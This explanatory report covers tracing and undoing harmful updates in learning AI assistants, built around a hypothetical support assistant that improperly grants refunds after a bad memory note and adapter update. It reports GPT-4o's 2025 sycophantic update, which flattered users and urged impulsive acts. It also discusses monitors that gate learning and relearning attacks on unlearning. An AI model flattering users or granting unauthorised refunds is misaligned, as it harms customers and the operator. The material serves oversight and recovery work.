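Even a detailed log may not be enough to reproduce an answer. The model picks its words partly at random, so the log must also include the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Rounding can also change the answer, because it makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In a common 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. The order in which a processor adds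 numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but if two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word. Zhao and colleagues therefore want operators to log how the server grouped requests.

Restored copies of a test environment can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an environment whose tools failed at random at 24 points and let a fixed program continue from restored copies. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the original run's position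 in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. Staff should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run as well as with other copies.

How closely a replay must match the original run depends on what staff want to learn. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld by rerunning the agent's recorded code without calling a model. With the declared settings, 42 replays reproduced the original's printed output, database changes and test results. When the researchers reset the random number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the gap came from harmless differences in printed text, and when that text didn't have to match, the counts were 66 and 70. But two replays of one run matched on every check and still had a hidden difference, which appeared when the same password-reset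 request produced different database entries in each.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that a firm may be unable to replay a case exactly if it rents the model from a supplier. The firm can instead rerun the case many times and compare how often the refund occurs.

### Replacing one component at a time

Let q(S) be the share of reruns in which state S grants the refund. The effect of a component c is

Δ(c) = q(S₃₂) − q(S₃₂ with c restored from S₀)

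The results might look like this:

| What staff restore | Refunds in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 |
| Router | 79 |
| Instructions | 81 |
| Memory, by removing the note | 62 |
| Adapter | 58 |
| Memory and adapter | 4 |

Removing the note prevents 18 refunds, restoring the adapter prevents 22, and doing both prevents 76. The combined effect is larger because either the note or the changed adapter can usually produce the refund without the other, so neither looks like the main cause when tested alone. If the refund had needed both, undoing either one would have prevented nearly all of the refunds, and the two separate effects would have added up to more than the total. Staff therefore have to test pairs of components as well as single ones.

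To divide the 76 points fairly, staff can average each change's effect over both possible orders. Removing the note prevents 18 refunds if they do it first and 54 if they have already restored the adapter, an average of 36. Restoring the adapter prevents an average of 40. These averages are called Shapley values, a term from game theory. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that estimates them for the steps of an agent's run by resampling a step and measuring how the outcomes shift. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the software's developer has validated it only on two synthetic models.

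These comparisons take many reruns. By the formula in the previous section, telling 80% from 62% takes about 96 reruns of each version. With ten of each, the margin of error would be about 39 points either way. Testing seven suspect components singly and in pairs takes 7 single tests and 21 pair tests. With the unchanged system, that makes 29 versions, or 2,900 reruns at 100 each. Staff can reduce this number by starting with the components that changed since the anchor.

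One successful rerun after a change does not show that the change fixed the failure, because the rerun might have succeeded anyway. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted failed agent runs at a random step with the agent's own original action, changing nothing, and 27.7% of the restarted runs succeeded.

Replacing a component can also change more than staff intend. Removing a note shortens the prompt, so staff need to replace it with padding of the same length, as in the memory experiments. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest keeping the words but changing their apparent source. In one experiment they cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it seemed to come from the model's own reasoning.

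Earlier mistakes may also have changed something outside the assistant. If the assistant recorded a false outage in the customer's account last week, removing the note from today's prompt does not correct the account. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of their own earlier work. Staff should therefore run the case with only the account corrected, with only the note removed, and with both changes.

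### Searching the update history

If the anchor handles the case correctly and version 32 does not, staff can search for the update that made the difference. Programmers call the method bisection. They test the version halfway through the range, keep the half that must contain the change, and repeat. Because 2⁵ = 32, five rounds are enough. If the fault arrived on night 19, the search goes like this:

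| Round | Version tested | Result | Updates still suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | Good | 17 to 32 |
| 2 | 24 | Bad | 17 to 24 |
| 3 | 20 | Bad | 17 to 20 |
| 4 | 18 | Good | 19 and 20 |
| 5 | 19 | Bad | 19 |

The firm must have kept every night's complete state, including the memory. Each round also needs enough reruns for a reliable verdict. If each verdict is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. To reach 95% overall, each would have to be right 99% of the time.

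Bisection finds the first bad update only if the fault persists once it appears. Suppose the assistant stored a bad note on night 5, the note expired on night 11, and the assistant learned the same lesson again on night 19. Version 16 passes, so the search moves to later versions and ends at night 19. That update did bring the fault back, but staff never look at night 5 or at the adapters that trained on that week's conversations.

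Gradual faults are harder to trace because there is no first bad update to find. If the refund rate rises by 2 percentage points a night, from 1% to 65%, the result of the search depends on where staff set the threshold for a bad version. The search will end at night 15 if the threshold is 30% of these refunds granted and at night 25 if it is 50%, though neither update did more harm than its neighbours. Staff can check whether the rate jumps or climbs by measuring it at several versions before they start the search. A steady climb suggests a cause that acts every night, such as the rule that rewards high ratings, and staff should look for that instead of a single bad update.

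A search can correctly identify the update on night 19 and still mislead, because that update may have done damage only in combination with a note from night 7. Staff therefore still need to substitute components within the update and test it with and without earlier notes.

### Which conversations taught the adapter?

If the evidence points to an adapter, staff will want to know which training examples are responsible. The direct test is to remove an example, train again and see whether the answer changes. Testing thousands of conversations this way would take thousands of training runs. Influence functions, a statistical tool that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

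Let L be the model's error on an example, ∇L(z) the gradient for a training example z, and ∇L(x) the gradient for the answer under investigation. With n training examples, removing z should raise the error on x by about

(1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The table H describes how sharply the total training error curves as the weights change. If x is the forbidden refund, a high score means the model would be less likely to grant it if trained without z, so z probably helped teach it to do so. The score is high when x and z push the weights in similar directions, especially directions that the rest of the data constrains only weakly.

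A model with a single weight shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose it learns the average of ten numbers, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will change the weight by (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9. The average of the other nine is 4, so the true change is −1.

H is much harder to work with for language models. For one adapter with 131,072 weights, it would have about 17 billion entries, so researchers use approximations. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. TrackStar, which Google researchers presented in 2025, searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for the examples that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. Of the methods they compared, TrackStar was the best at finding passages that changed the model's predictions, but keyword search was better at finding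 passages that stated the relevant fact. The text a model learned something from may therefore not be the text a person would pick out.

OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, finds passages in a model's training data that match the model's output word for word. The search takes seconds, but a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the output.

Researchers check influence scores by training many copies of a model on random subsets of the data and testing whether the scores predict how the copies differ. MAGIC, a 2025 method by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, closely predicted the results of real retraining by calculating the data's influence through the entire training run. It needs a training run that can be repeated exactly and a separate calculation for each model answer being traced.

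Zhe Li and colleagues tested influence functions on fine-tuned language models in 2024 and found that they performed poorly in most settings. This was partly because the method relied on approximations, and partly because changes in a model's weights were only loosely linked to changes in its behaviour.

The scores can also miss a cause that is repeated across many conversations. If 50 similar conversations taught the adapter to grant refunds, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so all 50 may get low scores. Staff should therefore use the scores to choose groups of suspect conversations, then test the effect of removing each group. They could retrain the adapter several times without the 50, and several times without 50 random conversations, then compare the refund rates. This is practical for a small adapter and gives much stronger evidence than the scores.

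Influence functions also don't explain how the training data came to be. They might identify a conversation from night 20 without showing that the assistant offered the refund in it because of a note from night 5. Only the provenance fields can connect that conversation to the note.

### Can a model find the fault by reading the log?

Running these tests is slow, so researchers have tried asking a language model to read the record of a failed run and identify the mistake. Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests this on systems in which several agents work together. The model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

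Later work has tried to improve on this. *AgenTracer* reports that advanced reasoning models generally scored below 10%. Its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on runs with known faults, some of them inserted on purpose. The model beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, the researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so they knew where the failure began. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

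Other methods give the model more help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy, then checks every step against them. For the support assistant, one rule would be that a refund needs a purchase date within the last 30 days. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judging model could run code and tests in a sandbox while it investigated failures on software tasks. Its best version scored 0.833 for agreement with people, compared with 0.929 between people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task when the agent had caused them.

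All these scores depend on questionable labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined, but did little better than chance on failures where replay confirmed the decisive step. A high score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of such rules, which several published systems clearly outperformed on some of the data.

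They also found that many failures have no decisive step. In a corpus of simulated customer service, they could verify a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task.

ReplayRCA tests diagnoses by replaying failed runs instead of using labels. In its simulated shop, agents calculate refunds, handle recalls and correct stock records. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the original agent finish, repeating this for a total of five runs. It does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the replacement's. It also removes free text from the replacement so that the diagnosing model can't use it to give the agent instructions.

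On 62 repeatable failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the stronger models, scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last step. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same runs again, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

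An action can repair a run without correcting the original cause of its failure. In some of the failures, the agent had never opened an attached image, and telling it to look was often enough. In the support assistant's case, a diagnosing model could correctly pick the step that issued the refund and replace it with a refusal, but the note and adapter would remain in place for the next customer. Most of this research looks for a faulty step within one run, but the operator of a learning system needs to find a faulty update from an earlier night. Having a model read the log is a quick way to decide which component to replace first, but staff still have to run the test.

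### What a diagnosis should leave behind

Once staff have confirmed the cause, they should turn the case into a permanent test. They can model their selection rules on those of Canale and Soulis, who kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and replaying its own action succeeded at most 20% of the time. Canale and Soulis also excluded runs that failed because of a server error. The support firm should check that its new test fails on version 32 and passes on the anchor, since a test that gives the same result on both doesn't measure this fault. A fault that appears in only a fifth of reruns would not meet these rules, so staff should store it as a limit on how often it occurs, such as no more than 2 refunds in 100 attempts.

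A change can make the assistant pass a single test case without fixing the underlying fault. The firm should therefore add versions of the case with different wording, products and dates, including days 30 and 31. It should also add some requests where a refund is correct, so that an assistant that refuses everyone doesn't pass. The test also has to include the memory and tool replies from the original case.

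Staff should also list every update the cause has affected. Chen and colleagues point out that one example is enough to prove that an attack works, but a recovery has to cover every place where the attack's influence could return. The same is true of an honest mistake. For the refund, the list would start with the note about outages and include the records derived from it, the conversations in which the assistant retrieved any of them, and the adapter versions trained on those conversations. Staff should mark which links they confirmed by substitution and which they only inferred from the logs. They should also include any later adapter that started from an affected version, even if its own training data contained no refunds.

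## Can a harmful update be undone?

Once staff have listed what a bad update affected, they can start to undo it. "Undo" can refer to four different jobs, and staff can finish one without starting the others.

| What staff undo | In the support assistant | Can the result be exact? |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the whole system | Put every part back as it was on a given night | Yes, if the firm saved every part |
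| One component | Detach an adapter or delete a note | Yes for that component, if the update changed nothing else |
| The influence of particular data | Make an adapter behave as if it had never trained on certain conversations | Only by retraining without them |
| Effects outside the system | Recover refunds, correct accounts, retract emails | Rarely |

"Exact" means that the system answers with the same probabilities as one that never had the update.

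### What an exact restoration needs

To restore the state S₃₉, the firm needs copies of all five parts from that night, the search index for the memory, and the software that connected the parts. If the supplier has since replaced the base model, the old adapters may no longer work with it.

Restoring a snapshot can also bring back data that was deliberately removed. If a customer had a record deleted on Monday, restoring Sunday's memory brings it back. If staff quarantined a bad note and the list of quarantined notes is stored in the snapshot, restoring an earlier version erases their decision. Chen and colleagues therefore treat approvals, quarantine lists and deletion receipts as lasting state that needs its own protection. The firm should keep them outside the snapshot and reapply them after every restoration.

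Detaching an adapter restores the base model exactly if the software has kept their weights separate. For an input x, the software calculates Wx + BAx, where W is the base model's weights and BA is the adapter's change to them. Detaching the adapter removes BAx and leaves W unchanged. Some operators merge the adapter to save time, storing W + BA as a single table. Subtracting BA later may not recover W exactly, because the stored sum is rounded. With three significant digits, 0.00123 + 0.456 is stored as 0.457, and subtracting 0.456 gives 0.001, which loses the last two digits of the original weight. Operators who merge should therefore keep the original file.

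Detaching the adapter also fails to restore the old behaviour if training changed anything else, or if the assistant still reads notes it wrote while the adapter was attached.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reversed an entire update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after the new version began to flatter ChatGPT's users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update was an ordinary version release, not automatic learning, but users' ratings had helped to train it.

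OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined many small training changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. Some were meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

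Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody flagged flattery specifically, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

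| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable; changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The new instructions removed much of the harm within hours. Replacing the model took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. An operator can likewise edit the instructions first, which is quick, and then restore the earlier weights, which is more thorough.

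Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good. It said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions. OpenAI made these promises within days of the reversal, so we can't tell from its two accounts whether the changes worked.

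OpenAI also said that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring the old weights would not by itself have changed any memories ChatGPT saved during those days.

### Thirty-six hours in the support assistant

Suppose that update 40 goes live in the support assistant at 2 a.m. on a Monday. It retrains the adapters and adds 200 memory records, each drafted from a single conversation. One of them, record 2100, wrongly says that an outage entitles any customer to a refund at any time. The alarm goes off at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, after 36 hours and 15,000 requests. By then, the fault has spread along several paths:

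- Update 40 → all 15,000 answers, since the retrained adapters helped to write them
- Record 2100 → 600 of Monday's conversations, in which the model read it
- Those 600 conversations → 12 of the 200 records in update 41, which ran at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, and the adapters that this update retrained
- Record 2100 and the 12 new records → 400 of Tuesday's conversations, which the next nightly update will use as training data
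- These 1,000 conversations → 80 improper refunds and 30 emails that promise more

Restoring the adapters alone would help only briefly. The model would still read the 13 bad records and grant some refunds, customers would rate those conversations highly, and the next nightly update would train the fault back into the adapters.

Even restoring the whole state doesn't keep the fault from returning if the nightly job then trains on Tuesday's logs. In the earlier notation, Sₜ₊₁ = U(Sₜ, eₜ), so the fault can return through either the state S or the experience e. Staff must therefore also keep the affected conversations out of the training data.

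| Response | Bad records left | Other new records lost | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete record 2100 | 12 | 0 | Still carry both nights' training |
| Restore the adapters from update 39 | 13 | 0 | Clean until the next nightly update |
| Restore everything from update 39 | 0 | 387 | Clean, with two nights of training lost |
| Remove record 2100 and everything it led to | 0, if the log is complete | 0 | Restored, then retrained on unaffected conversations |

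The last option looks best, but it depends on staff finding every descendant. If they have a 95% chance of finding each of the 12 records, they have a 46% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²).

It is also hard to say which records count as descendants of a faulty update. The faulty adapters contributed to every answer from Monday morning onwards, so strictly speaking all 200 records in update 41 descend from update 40. The other 199 records in update 40 do not, because they come from conversations the assistant had on Sunday, before anything went wrong.

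The firm can avoid choosing between speed and completeness by first restoring everything from update 39 and keeping a copy of the faulty state offline. Staff can then return the 199 unaffected records to service and review the other 188 from update 41. At a minute each, the review takes about three hours. This gives customers a safe assistant immediately and restores most of the lost lessons within a day or two.

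### Finding every descendant

How much a careful removal destroys depends on how the system wrote its records. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) treat everything the model could see when it wrote a record as a parent of that record. This rule avoids guessing which text influenced the model. It includes text that had no influence, but it doesn't miss any influence that came through the prompt.

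If staff forget a random share p of the source messages and a record draws on f of them, directly or through older records, the chance that the record survives is about

(1 − p)ᶠ

The support assistant drafts each record from one conversation, and 6% of Monday's conversations contained record 2100, so about 6% of that night's records are suspect. If it had drafted each record from 50 conversations, about 95% would be suspect, because the chance that none of the 50 contained record 2100 is 0.94⁵⁰, or 4.5%. Ameur and colleagues saw the same effect with real models. When a model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, forgetting 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of its memories. When it wrote from four messages at a time, forgetting 1% removed 3.8%, and the memories also led to better answers.

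The researchers also tried a narrower rule, which would keep more, by listing only the three most similar texts as a record's parents. But a record can copy a detail from a text outside those three. The problem is worse in systems that keep no links at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a system that condenses its memories without recording their sources loses the links that a later deletion would need to follow.

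Current memory systems mostly don't update descendants when a source changes. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced sources in six systems, including Mem0, and found that 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items remained in use. Their method first withdraws every descendant, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. It returns an item to service only after the item and everything it depends on have passed a check.

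This left no affected item in use, but the design guarantees that result if the record of what influenced what is complete. The share of items restored is more informative. On records of tool use, the method restored 22% of the repairable items after a deletion and 45% after a correction. On a second set of tasks, it restored only 5% after a deletion, because most of the items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. A firm should therefore expect to recover more items if it can correct a wrong record than if it can only delete it.

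*MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a system that traces a memory's ancestors each time an agent retrieves it, and treats the memory as less reliable if any of them is bad. Staff therefore don't have to search the whole store, but the system relies on the same links.

### Does the repaired memory stay repaired?

Removing bad records helps only if it stops the failure. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 150 invented cases from shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, a faulty memory had already led an agent to a wrong answer, and the researchers told every method which memory was at fault. Their method traces the fault through the agent's claims, plans and actions, keeps whatever has independent support, and reruns only the steps that the new answer needs.

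The researchers checked whether each method corrected the answer, then asked the last question again in a fresh session with the repaired memory. The last column below combines the two results.

| Repair | Answer corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Corrected and stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% |
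| Selective repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Selective repair, but rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |

Erasing all the memories worked poorly, probably because many answers needed the good ones. Selective repair corrected the most answers, but more of them failed again than when a language model chose the repairs. Rerunning nearly every step gave the most lasting corrections but took about four times as many model calls as selective repair (24.0 per case against 5.7).

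Most of the repeat failures under selective repair involved outdated records that an earlier deletion or correction should have removed. The test provides little evidence about derived memories, because 141 of the 143 counted as independently supported and stayed in place. A single trusted source counted as support, even if it backed only part of the memory. The researchers also ran each setup only once and used GPT-4o, an older model, for the main results.

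### Can a lesson be removed from the weights?

Staff can delete a record on its own, but an adapter mixes the effects of thousands of conversations in the same weights. Removing the influence of some of those conversations is called unlearning. The result is judged against a model retrained without them, and the only sure way to meet that standard is to retrain.

In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed to make a model forget training data. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model after each slice. To forget one example, the developer restores the version of that shard's model saved before the example was added and retrains from there without it. With ten equal shards,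 this repeats at most a tenth of the training.

The support firm already has most of what it needs for this, because it trains one adapter per product and can save them every night. It can go back to the adapters from update 39 and repeat the later training without the suspect conversations. But the shards must be separate, and the assistant's shared memory can transfer lessons between them, because a record learned from one product's customers can shape another product's conversations.

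Gradient methods avoid retraining. They run ordinary training in reverse, raising the model's error on the data to be forgotten. A typical version minimises

L_keep(θ) − αL_forget(θ)

where L_keep is the error on data the model should still handle well, L_forget is the error on the unwanted data, and α sets the balance. The second error can grow without limit, so training for too long can damage the model's other abilities. Later variants weaken the push as the model forgets, or teach it to answer "I don't know".

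The third approach subtracts a change in the weights. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a developer can make a model less toxic by training a copy of it on toxic text, measuring how the copy's weights moved, and subtracting that movement from the original model's weights. A firm might subtract a bad update in the same way. This restores the earlier model exactly, apart from rounding, only if no training has happened since the update.

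Subtracting a harmful update after further training may not give the weights the model would have had without it. Suppose a weight starts at 0, and each night's training moves it halfway to the value that suits that night's data. On a bad night that value is 8, so the weight moves to 4. The next night's data are good and the value is 2, so the weight moves to 3. Subtracting the bad night's change of 4 gives −1, but without the bad night the weight would be 1. The subtraction overshoots because the good night's training had already corrected part of the error.

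### Does removed knowledge come back?

After a developer makes a model forget certain content, further training often brings that content back, even when the new data are harmless and contain none of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes this pattern. Ideally, a model retrained from scratch without the content would not start producing it, because the model never learned it.

One way to test whether a model still holds facts that were supposedly removed is to split them into two groups, train the model on the first and test it on the second. If the facts are unrelated, learning the first group can't teach the model the second, so any facts it recovers from the second group must still have been in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites 2024 work by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which recovery exceeded 88%.

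More recently, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reported that models treated with common gradient methods quickly regained what they had lost when trained on it again. The paper's own method resisted this relearning better, but not as well as full retraining. The common methods probably suppress certain outputs and leave the knowledge in place, an explanation that *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes from earlier research. RMU's quick failure in the biology experiment described earlier fits this explanation.

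*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. After unlearning with its method, JensUn, a model correctly answered 3% of questions about the removed facts, even after further training on unrelated data. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on some of the removed topics and asked about three others. It answered 5% correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 15% after 1,000. None of the other methods tested held up under further training, and JensUn did so only when the researchers ran the unlearning for twice as long as usual.

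These results matter more for a system that learns in use, because a frozen model won't relearn what it has forgotten unless somebody retrains it. The support assistant trains every night, and if each night takes 50 steps, it reaches 1,000 steps in 20 days. Training on its ordinary conversations might revive less of the unlearned material than training on the researchers' chosen topics did, but staff would still have to test for the old fault after every update. The experiments tested facts, and learned habits could behave differently. For an adapter, going back to a clean saved version and retraining is more reliable than unlearning and takes fairly little compute, so unlearning makes most sense where no clean version exists.

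### Effects outside the system

None of these methods recovers the 80 refunds. Wang and colleagues state that their rollback can't undo an irreversible action, and that rerunning a step with outside effects requires a tool that staff can reset or a second action that compensates for the first. The firm could ask the 80 customers to return the money its assistant gave them, but it may lose their goodwill, or it could accept the loss.

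Chen and colleagues suggest sorting outside effects by whether staff can correct them, revoke them or only report them. The firm can correct a false outage record in a customer's account, and it can revoke a password that the assistant disclosed. But if the assistant sent one customer's address to another, the firm can only tell the people concerned.

Some outside effects also return to the assistant as input. A customer who received one of the 30 emails may forward it next month as proof that the firm owes a refund, and the assistant will read it as part of the new request. It may also read a help article that staff wrote from the bad record. Staff therefore have to correct those documents, or mark the affected accounts, before they can consider the fault closed.

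Deleted data can survive in storage as well. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in conversations, had a model write memories from them, and then deleted the originals. Someone who obtained all the stored files and current keys could recover 70 of the secrets, since copies remained in summaries, backups and unused parts of the database. Giving each record its own encryption key and destroying the key only reduced the number to 67, because the summaries had different keys.

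Their solution makes each record's key depend on the keys of the records it came from. Destroying one source's key then makes every record derived from it unreadable, including copies in old backups, and nobody could recover any of the 71 secrets. This would let a firm keep snapshots for rollback without reviving data a customer asked it to erase. It doesn't erase a fact that the customer repeated in another message, a fact the model has learned in its weights, or a copy that left the system earlier. Destroying a key is also permanent, so the method is better suited to deletion requests than to a note that staff only suspect is harmful.

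### Preventing the damage

Some effects of a bad update are permanent and the rest take work to trace, so it is usually better to stop the update before it takes effect. The simplest way is to withhold each update until it has passed the release gate and a person has approved it.

Testing updates before release also delays the good ones. Suppose a good nightly update improves 20 answers a day, and testing holds it back for two days. Each update then reaches users too late to improve 40 answers. If one update in 50 would have caused 80 wrong refunds, at a cost of $40 each, testing saves $3,200 for every 2,000 answers that miss an improvement. The delay is worthwhile if a better answer is worth less than $1.60, even before counting the cost of cleaning up. This assumes that the tests catch the bad update, and rarer or milder faults would lower the $1.60 threshold.

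The firm can also choose what the system learns from. Some AI safety researchers propose letting the system learn from each answer only after a monitor approves it. If the monitor rejects an answer, the system tries again without learning from the rejected one. The researchers expect this to reduce the system's ability only slightly, but that has yet to be tested.

Keeping a tested older version ready shortens the time a harmful update stays in use. At 10,000 requests a day, a rollback that takes 24 hours, as OpenAI's did, exposes another 10,000 requests to the fault, while one that takes ten minutes exposes about 70. The old version must work with the current tools and refund policy, so staff should practise the rollback before they need it.

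Pacchiardi and colleagues propose circuit-breakers that automatically pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects that the system's behaviour is becoming unpredictable. They have not tested the idea, but a pause has an advantage over a full rollback because the assistant can keep answering customers without learning from them. If an alarm had paused learning on Monday evening, update 41 would not have run, no other records in the memory would have been derived from record 2100, and Monday's conversations would not have reached the adapters.

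A pause also does little harm when the alarm is false. If false alarms occurred on 5% of nights, the firm would lose about 18 nights of learning a year, and it could recover most of that by training on the saved conversations later. It can therefore set a sensitive threshold for pausing and require stronger evidence before restoring an old version. A pause doesn't remove a fault that is already in service, so staff still have to decide quickly whether to switch versions.

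Saving every version takes less storage if only the adapters and the memory change. If each product's adapter has 26 million weights of two bytes each, ten adapters take up about half a gigabyte a night, or 190 gigabytes a year. Saving all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model every night would take about 51,000 gigabytes a year. A firm that saves all the weights could keep every version for a month and only one a week after that, but if staff discovered a fault late, the firm might lose up to a week of good lessons when it rolled back.

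## What do current systems provide?

The support firm could build these controls itself, but most firms buy or download their AI systems, so what they can inspect, test and undo depends on what the maker has built in. Six questions are useful for comparing the products available in December 2026: what changes during use, who can see the change, what decides where a request goes, which tests come before a change, what logs exist, and who can restore an earlier state. Makers publish only part of what they do, so a product may have controls that aren't publicly documented.

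### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

In the three best-known consumer assistants, ordinary use changes the memory but not the weights. Conversations may still affect the weights of future models, because OpenAI can train on personal users' chats unless they turn this off. By default, it doesn't train on business accounts' content.

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of facts that the model noted during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its successor, which launched on 4 June 2026, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026). A background process goes through a user's past conversations and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT remembers. When a trip ends, for example, it can change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026". This removes stale notes that nobody would have thought to correct, but the memory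 can also change without the user asking.

Users can read a summary of the result and correct it. The summary can leave out details that ChatGPT may still use, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (updated October 2026). ChatGPT can also show the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to an answer in a list below it, but this list may be incomplete too.

Claude's memory is easier to check. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as it stood in November 2026, Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, and users can open, edit or delete each one. An older version, which a few organisations still use, writes one summary every 24 hours. By default Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never saves some kinds of information, including financial account numbers.

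Gemini users can add, edit and delete facts about themselves, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Gemini can also use past chats and, since January 2026, Google services such as Gmail and Photos if the user connects them. Gemini can label answers that used saved information, but Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

Documentation can lag behind a product that changes often. In June 2026, 9to5Google (2026) found that Gemini's voice mode could already refer to past chats, while a settings page still listed the memory feature as "coming soon" to voice mode.

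### Where a lesson can travel

Some of these products separate permission to read memory from permission to write it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that since 27 August, users have been able to let a temporary chat read their memories. The chat still can't add memories unless the user saves it. In the notation used for routing, r is the user's memory and w is empty for an unsaved chat.

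Projects, which group related chats, limit how far a lesson spreads. ChatGPT's project-only memory prevents chats in a project from using outside memories, and outside chats from using the project's memories. By default, chats in a Claude project can use both the project's memory and the user's general memory. New lessons are saved in the project's memory, but chats outside any project can use them too. If a support worker kept one Claude project per product, a note about the backup product's outage couldn't appear in the invoicing project, but it could appear in a chat outside any project unless the worker had turned off the setting that links the backup project to the rest of the account.

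Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes rules detailed enough for an outsider to predict every switch between models. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically moving Plus and Pro subscribers from its fast mode to its reasoning mode, so these subscribers now choose the mode themselves. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes, and Anthropic also switches models when its safety checks flag a conversation.

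### Can a user or an employer undo what an assistant learned?

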